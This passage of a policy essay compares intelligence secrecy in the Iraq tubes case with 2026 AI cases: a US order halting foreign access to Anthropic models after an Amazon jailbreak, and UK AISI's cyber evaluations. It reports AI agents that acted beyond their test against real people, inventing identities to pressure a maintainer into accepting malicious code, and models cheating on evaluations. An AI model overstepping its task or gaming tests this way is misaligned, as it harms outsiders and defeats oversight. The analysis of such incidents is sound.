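The tubes had nearly the same inside diameter as Zippe's rotors, which made the CIA's theory look plausible. Their walls were more than three times as thick, which would make a rotor much heavier and harder to keep steady. But the CIA's chart in the estimate left out the rocket tubes and gave Zippe's walls as up to 2.8 mm thick. When Energy Department analysts asked Zippe, he said his walls had never been thicker than 1 mm.

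The CIA also had contractors spin the tubes. In January 2003 it reported that one had run for two hours at 90,000 revolutions a minute, the speed a centrifuge would need. In May, after the invasion, it corrected the time to 65 minutes and disclosed that only one of 31 tests had reached that speed without visible damage to the tube. According to the Energy Department, a usable tube should survive about 20% above its working speed, or 108,000 revolutions a minute. The tubes that the contractors ran to failure broke between 96,000 and 100,100. The CIA had not involved the department in planning the tests because, a CIA analyst said when asked, the agency was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

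Even the classified wording exaggerated how much support the CIA had. "Most agencies" included two that collect intelligence but do not analyse all the evidence. Among the four that did, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed with the Energy and State departments. Readers of the public paper learned that "some" specialists disagreed, but not that these included the government's own nuclear experts.

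Officials said they omitted the agencies' names so that Iraq would not learn that a cover story about rockets was believable. This is a real concern in general, but it was weak here because Iraq had given inspectors the rocket explanation six years earlier.

### What the Senate committee found

The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff spent a year on the inquiry, read more than 30,000 pages and interviewed over 200 people. The committee's members approved the findings unanimously, according to *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* (2004), from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden. The committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their judgements to the public by removing the caveats. It examined two disputes between agencies, over the tubes and the drones, and in both the dissenters were the leading experts.

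The committee was just as critical of the classified estimate, finding that most of its main judgements exaggerated the evidence or were not supported by it. Analysts had assumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes and interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit that assumption. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no such programmes, many analysts discounted the results. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration, though Prados argues that documents released later support the charge that the administration was campaigning for war.

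Outsiders had to wait for much of this. The White House released the estimate's main findings in July 2003, four months after the invasion. The following January, researchers at a Washington institute compared the agencies' claims with the UN inspectors' findings (Carnegie Endowment, *Intelligence Failures*, 2004). In June 2004 the CIA answered a request for the whole estimate with 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text, according to the National Security Archive (2004). The CIA also reportedly wanted to black out about half of the committee's report, but settled for 16% after a month of argument with senators.

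### How far secrecy explains the mistake

Secrecy explains the public's false confidence better than it explains the original error. The classified estimate also stated flatly, and wrongly, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A citizen who had read all of it would have had more doubts about the tubes but probably still reached the wrong conclusion.

Secrecy did make the error harder to correct. If the analysis had been public, Zippe could have told journalists how thick his rotors were, and engineers could have objected to the spin tests. Openness would have helped less with the chemical stockpile, where there was little evidence to examine. Outsiders also didn't need the estimate to have doubts about the tubes. In September 2002 David Albright, a former weapons inspector, publicly questioned the CIA's explanation. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head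 of the UN's nuclear agency told the Security Council that he had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets.

Secrecy does not fully excuse legislators, who could read the dissents before they voted. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, pressed the CIA to declassify more. Three days after the public paper came out, the CIA's director released a letter saying that Iraq seemed, for now, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. The letter partly corrected the paper's warning about an attack but had little effect on the debate.

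The comparison with AI has limits. Iraq's government was hostile and had lied to inspectors, whereas the main American developers let officials test their models. Officials can also repeat a doubtful AI test in a week. In 2002 the administration was arguing that a danger was large, but the present White House mostly opposes regulating AI, so a public summary that drops qualifications today may well understate the risk.

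### The case for closed briefings

People can speak more frankly in closed briefings. At an open hearing, an official who knew that a model could break into a common type of hospital equipment would have to avoid questions about it. In a closed hearing, she could name the equipment, explain how the attack worked and admit that her team had only three days for the test. A company could describe an accident without frightening its customers. Senators could ask basic questions without worrying about how they would look on television.

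The Iraq case partly supports the argument that secrecy encourages candour. In the classified estimate, the agencies included dissents and admitted how little they knew about Iraq's chemical stockpile. They might have written something blander if they had expected to publish every word. But candour is of little use if few legislators read the document or nobody in the room can judge the evidence. Officials could let outside experts with security clearances attend briefings and question the briefers.

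Governments could also publish disagreements without the evidence behind them. When the US government released its main judgements on Iran in 2007, it named two bodies, including the Energy Department, that had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire nuclear weapons programme. It did not release the underlying intelligence.

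## The June 2026 order cutting off foreign access to two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. Officials published neither the order nor the evidence behind it. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, a leaked letter and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

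### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters, which are smaller AI systems that check each request and block dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards.

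The times below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies partly on unnamed sources.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards |
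| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The department relied on a 2018 export control law, though specialists doubted that the rules covered models that customers use remotely.

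Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on a list, which he could change "at any time". When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

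Anthropic also added a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it blocks harmless programming requests more often as well. If the filter failed 1% of the time, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

### What officials said the danger was

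Reuters saw a copy of Lutnick's letter of 12 June. The Reuters story, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that the letter gave one reason for the order, officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic says the letter gave no details and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

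The connection between the jailbreak and the danger described in the letter is unclear. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy could, so a ban based on nationality would be an odd way to address one. Anthropic was also already blocking access from hostile countries, according to Axios. The two concerns could be connected if a foreign agency opened an account through a front company and then used the jailbreak to get hacking help that Fable 5 was supposed to refuse.

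Officials gave reporters a stronger case, but anonymously. The main accounts are Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* summarises a further claim, from Semafor. The public has only unnamed sources for each of these:

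| Claim | Reported by | Reply or public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof" | Politico | No published NSA finding |
| At least five other companies also raised concerns | Axios | No company named |
| The jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos | Fox Business | Anthropic denies it |
| A group linked to China may already have used the jailbreak | The Executive Brief, citing Semafor | No evidence given |
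| Officials begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate | Politico | A person close to Anthropic says they only set a 90-minute deadline |

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March, defended the order under his own name. In a post that Tom's Hardware quotes, he said his account was what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside government. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

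In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He said there had been no review across agencies and that none was required. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, and mentioned CAISI.

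However, Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. CAISI could have cleared this up by publishing its results, but days before the order, officials had told it to stop publishing.

### What Anthropic and outside researchers found

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

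This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not beyond other models. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because a jailbreak that works on an easy task might also work on one that only Fable 5 could manage. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. But the company had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, and its post doesn't include the prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

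A few outsiders read Amazon's report. Anthropic gave it to Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, and asked for her assessment. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions network defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

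On 14 June Stamos and other security specialists published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It had about 80 signatures at first and nearly 150 two days later, including some from people at Nvidia and Adobe. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken a useful tool away from defenders. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that they asked the government to lift the order and commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. Most of the signatories had probably not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how defenders use these models than of what Amazon found.

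Legislators asked for the evidence as well. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask which technical tests the decision was based on, who had taken part in them, and whether models still on sale had the same abilities (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They offered a classified discussion if necessary. In August the five senators who wrote about the unpublished framework were still asking how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk.

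### Reactions abroad

Britain was better informed than most countries because AISI had tested both models before their release. In the House of Lords on 16 June, one member defended the American action as a response to security flaws, with "no sinister or hidden agenda". Another said AISI had found ways around the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister said the government was "in touch with the US Government", but did not say whether it had seen the American evidence (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Britain also asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

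The European Union's cybersecurity agency had negotiated access to Mythos 5 only that month (German Marshall Fund, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). Days after the agency lost access, the European Commission said it was still assessing the practical effects. Its spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

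None of these officials said that Washington had shown them its evidence. They hardly discussed whether the danger was real and talked mainly about their dependence on American technology. Benjamin Haddad, the French minister for Europe, said the continent could not settle for being an open market for technology that others controlled (Rennolds 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. America's allies had no published analysis to question, whereas China had been able to question the calculation behind the CFC-11 findings in front of the other treaty members. G7 leaders met Amodei the following week but did not discuss the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI.

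Researchers in Europe disagreed about how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment in European models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that many companies seemed reluctant to leave American suppliers. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Less than two weeks after the order, the US government asked OpenAI to restrict a model too.

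### Did users turn to Chinese models?

The five senators feared a shift to Chinese open-weight models, which had already begun before the order. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of weekly American use since February, up from an average of 11% the year before (Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*). Chinese companies made the four most-used models there in the week of the order. By mid-July they had the top five, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

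Price explains much of this. Gordon reports that a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times as much. The start-up Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek in June, said the switch would save it millions. The order probably gave some customers another reason to switch. Developers told The Information they had been "burned" by building products on Fable 5 and then losing it. But the usage figures show no sudden change that only the order could explain.

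According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face's security team also used a Chinese model to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's agents, because American models refused too many of its requests (Sen. Adam Schiff's office). Anthropic's new filter could make this problem worse, since it blocks more harmless work.

### The request to OpenAI

In late June two White House offices, including Cairncross's, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. A source told Axios that the offices cited security concerns (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). The US government had not previously asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to find threats before attackers could use the model (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after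 Trump administration cites national security concerns*).

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios reported that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been discussing the model with officials for a month but had not expected such tight limits. OpenAI confirmed the request and objected to making this kind of process permanent.

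The restrictions ended in early July. A White House official then said that no permission to release a model "is required or granted" and that companies decided for themselves when to release one (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). About a week later, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

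The limits on GPT-5.6 did much less damage than the Anthropic order, because nobody lost a tool they were already using. But outsiders could not tell what had changed by July.

### Could the government have published its reasons?

The best defence of the Anthropic order is that officials had very little time. Amazon raised the alarm two days after Fable 5's release, when anyone could sign up to use it. If the jailbreak did unlock Mythos's abilities, attackers might have used it that weekend. The Ozone Trends Panel could take well over a year to check its data because the ozone layer was changing slowly.

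A simple calculation shows why officials might be right to act on weak evidence. Suppose a shutdown costs C, a major cyberattack would do damage H, and the shutdown lowers the probability of that attack by p. The shutdown is worthwhile if:

p × H > C

Suppose, for illustration, that the shutdown costs $500 million and an attack would cost $50 billion. Officials could then justify the shutdown if they believed it lowered the probability of an attack by more than one percentage point. The dispute is mainly about the size of that reduction. Anthropic argues that attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or a free Chinese model. If so, shutting down Fable 5 would hardly reduce the danger.

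Officials could have given a short public explanation on 12 June, even though they could not have published a full assessment that day. In December 2020 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to disconnect a network management program made by SolarWinds. It published the order immediately, named the affected versions and said attackers were already exploiting them, without explaining how to carry out the attack.

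By 30 June officials had even less reason to stay silent, because Anthropic had blocked the technique and described it publicly in general terms. Officials could have published a page or two explaining what Amazon had found, which other models they had tested, whether the NSA and CAISI agreed, and why the new filter was enough. If part of the case rested on intelligence about a Chinese group, they could have stated the conclusion without revealing the sources, as the government did with its 2007 judgements on Iran.

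An explanation would also help the next company judge which jailbreaks could lead to a shutdown. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The government could publish a rating on such a scale without revealing the technique. It would need its own testers to check the rating, because the companies writing the scale also sell the models.

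## The UK AI Security Institute: a security body that publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the US government cut off foreign access to them. It studies many of the same dangers as the American agencies and works closely with British intelligence, yet it regularly publishes results on named American models. CAISI has not published such results in a report of its own since December 2024. AISI's record therefore helps show how much secrecy a security agency needs.

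### Remit and partners

AISI is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". On 14 February 2025 the government changed the "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security". Ministers said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

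The change was smaller than it sounded. AISI was already testing for chemical, biological and cyber risks in 2024, and after the change it still surveyed 2,028 people in Britain about emotional support from chatbots. (A third had used AI for this or for company in the past year.)

AISI has close links with intelligence. Adam Beaumont, its director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications. AISI also consults the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, on its cyber tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Beaumont wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that AISI had run exercises and briefings with national security partners, but he did not describe what they covered.

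Companies give AISI access to their models voluntarily, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards off. The British government has signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI. A company that disliked AISI's results could presumably stop cooperating, as in the United States.

### Results without model names

AISI published the Trends Report in December 2025. It combines two years of tests on more than 30 models, and AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. These are some of the main results:

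| Ability | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone in their first years on the job | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified tasks in copying itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

Biologists with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions. The best model scored roughly 61%. AISI also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Getting around one model's safeguards took an expert ten minutes, and getting around those of another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

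AISI warned that success in a controlled test might not carry over to the real world, and that its testers might not have brought out everything the models could do. The charts plot the best score that any model had reached by each date, so the line can never fall, and a lucky score can raise it permanently.

The report does not name the models, so a hospital choosing between two AI products can't use it to find out which one took ten minutes to break. The ozone treaty's production data are also pooled, but this does less harm because the treaty's limits apply to the combined figures.

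The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, a figure AISI called an upper bound. By February 2026 AISI had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the first rate, task length grows 2.8-fold in a year (2^(12/8)), and at the second, 5.9-fold. Two models released in April then exceeded the faster trend. Anyone who had relied on the first estimate could see that it was out of date.

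### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

AISI gave much more detail about Mythos Preview, publishing its evaluation within about a week of Anthropic's announcement of the model on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level, a level at which no model had completed any task before April 2025.

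The second was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI later used for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. But it failed to finish another exercise, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

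The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that its performance against good defences was still unknown.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had finished it before.

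### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026

AISI spent five months working with the American security company SpecterOps to build a harder network, Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The NCSC helped review the network's security design, and the builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI told the models only their goal, which was to take control of the research systems.

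AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. The detailed figures below are from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

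AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI devoted much of the technical report to the test's limits. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff to respond. The testers also switched off one set of Windows defences because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and didn't use cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

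AISI also admitted that an error in its network setup let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them a better starting position than the designers intended.

This mistake matters more than the small number of runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 78% chance of succeeding in each run, it would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²), so its true success rate was probably at least 78%. But the mistake could have helped the model in every run, and more runs on the same network would not have shown by how much. NASA's two satellite ozone instruments had a similar problem: they agreed partly because they shared a damaged plate.

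Irregular, a security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, reached a more cautious conclusion. It reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, since the testers used different targets and AISI's had the setup error. A reader who wants to know whether a well-run hospital network is safe has to weigh them without a panel's help.

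### When AISI's own test went wrong

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AI agents working on a cyber exercise had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet for up to three days. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. A week later it published its *Incident Report*, along with a 35-page technical report.

The staff had run the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm.

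These figures imply that Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five. That is not a reliable rate for the model, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages for the others, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up.

AISI accepted much of the blame. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved, and had no system for monitoring the agents in real time. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the task appear impossible to finish without breaking the rules.

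This account was frank, but AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret, because the agents had acted in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and at least one maintainer had seen the results. AISI also investigated itself, although it said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. In October it published further posts on its new security measures and on why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

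Two other disclosures are better evidence of candour, since outsiders would probably never have learned of the problems otherwise. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which casts doubt on its scores. In April, it reported that an agent inside a closed test environment had identified the organisation running the test and one of the operators.

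### What AISI withholds

AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret, especially in chemistry and biology. It has private sets of more than 280 questions in each subject. The Trends Report gives average scores and general topics, such as how to design an experiment, and labels some laboratory tasks only as "anonymised". It reports, for example, that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment if they used AI instead of the internet alone, but it doesn't identify the steps the AI helped with.

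The case for secrecy is stronger for biological risks than for cybersecurity. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, and publicity encourages customers to install the fix. People's vulnerability to a virus can't be fixed as quickly.

AISI protects companies' secrets too. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its October 2024 post, explained that only staff on a named list can see information about a given test. Staff use separate code names for the company and the test. AISI also keeps part of its method secret from the companies so that they cannot prepare a model for its questions.

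AISI may also leave some whole evaluations unpublished. Its list of posts includes no report on its tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the public could not check the claim in the House of Lords that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards. An independent account of what the models could do would have been especially useful in June 2026, when America's allies were trying to judge the order against Anthropic.

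### Who decides what AISI publishes

The 2024 post is the closest thing to a publication policy. In it, AISI said that testers need enough time to report their findings to the company before release. It did not set a rule for when the public should get the results, or say whether a company could ask for changes or a delay. AISI was also still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might affect national security.

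AISI could soften or postpone a bad result to keep its access to models. As one safeguard, it writes down its methods and the kinds of conclusion it expects to report before it receives a model. Its research directors and outside advisers can then comment on the plan. This makes it harder to change the test after seeing a poor result, but outsiders could check for changes only if AISI published each plan with the results.

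AISI has published findings that companies are unlikely to have welcomed. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks through open-source software in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Earlier OpenAI models had done so less often. The August disclosure embarrassed both Anthropic and OpenAI. These reports show that developers have no general veto over what AISI publishes, but not whether AISI has dropped or delayed other reports.

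An alarming result can also be good advertising. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the August incident was a stunt to show off how powerful the models were. AISI admitted its own mistakes, which makes a stunt unlikely. But OpenAI sells cyber models to security teams, and a government report that its model broke into a hardened network may help it sell them.

SpecterOps also has a commercial tie to OpenAI. On 5 November it announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network (SpecterOps, 2026), five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on the network SpecterOps had helped build. There is no sign that the tie affected the result, and much of the five months of building work must have been done before then. An ozone author with a similar tie would have to declare it, and AISI could easily have disclosed this one in its announcement as a precaution.

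### Could outsiders repeat the tests?

Beaumont called AISI's evaluations "reproducible". AISI can reproduce them because it can run the same test on each new model, and outsiders can partly reproduce them. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which governments, companies and universities use, so an outsider can run similar tests on an open-weight model and compare the results.

Nobody outside the institute could reproduce the biology results in the Trends Report without the questions and the names of the models. To reproduce the results in the December report, an outside team would need the Zero Energy network and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards. OpenAI offers special cyber models to approved security companies, so one of those companies might come close, but a university in Brazil or China would find it much harder.

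AISI's published data can still be useful to people who can't repeat the test. In April, the writer Drew Breunig noticed in the Mythos Preview results that the model kept getting further as AISI spent more on running it. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports Breunig's conclusion that defenders may have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. He could not have reached it from a single pass mark or a statement that the model was dangerous.

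### Has publication helped attackers?

Attackers can read the same reports and learn, for example, that a larger budget improves the odds of success. There is little sign so far that this has helped them. In September 2026, five months after the Mythos Preview evaluation, Martin wrote that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

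Attacks that used AI did then increase. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed this largely to hacking software that anyone can get, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses that attackers used were new, which makes it less likely that they had learned from AISI's reports.

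The evidence is limited, because attackers rarely explain where they got an idea, and the December report had been out for only a few days by 5 December. It also applies only to reports like AISI's, which give success rates, times and costs, and describe the models' methods in general terms. Publishing full transcripts of the successful attacks could be much more dangerous.

The benefits of publishing are easier to see. The NCSC responded to the December results with a public warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A company director who doubts the warning can look up the test behind it, including its weaknesses. GCHQ could have sent the same warning without the test, but directors would have had to take it on trust.

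### One government's team

Each AISI evaluation is closer to a single study than to an ozone assessment. AISI credits *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) to its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team and doesn't name individual authors. The outside experts who checked the network's design had worked with AISI on the project, and one group was part of British intelligence. The ozone panel names its authors, who come from many countries, and sends their drafts to outside reviewers twice.

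AISI sometimes submits its research to outside review. Its study of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants, appeared in the journal *Science*. But a full review of every capability test would take too long. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published less than three weeks later. The latest ozone assessment took more than two years, and an AI assessment that took that long would appear after customers had moved on to other models.

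AISI could get some outside scrutiny without much delay by naming a report's authors, giving a few foreign specialists a week to read the draft, and publishing their objections with the report.

Other governments have no formal right to question AISI's results. China could use a treaty meeting to question the ozone panel about its CFC-11 calculations. A Chinese official who doubts the Zero Energy result, however, can write to AISI or criticise it in public, but AISI has no duty to answer.

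Even so, the two sides seem to agree on the broad conclusion. Martin reported in September that China's top intelligence official had voiced concerns similar to those of Britain and its allies about AI and cyberattacks. The official may have reached that view from Chinese sources. AISI's reports at least give Chinese officials specific figures to compare with their own tests, which a classified American result could not.

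## International scientific panels on AI

Staff of a single government write AISI's reports. Two international expert groups review AI research more broadly, much as the ozone panels do for the atmosphere. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which came out in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), published its first report in July 2026. Neither group has a right to test unreleased models or read classified results.

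### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, leads it, and Britain provides the secretariat. The UK government published the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in 2024, when the secretariat was part of the UK's AI Safety Institute. The first full edition, the work of 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025.

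Thirty countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. The panel commented on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers decided what to include. This process is closer to the ozone assessment's than to that of the UN climate panel, whose report summaries governments approve line by line. Outside reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies could correct mistakes about their models but did not have to supply unpublished results.

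The International AI Safety Report 2025 treated some harms as well established, such as scams, fake sexual images of real people and biased decisions. It described newer and less certain evidence that AI could help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Experts disagreed most about whether people might lose control of advanced AI. Some thought this implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group thought it improbable but serious enough to prepare for. The report set out all three positions, so governments could see how divided the experts were.

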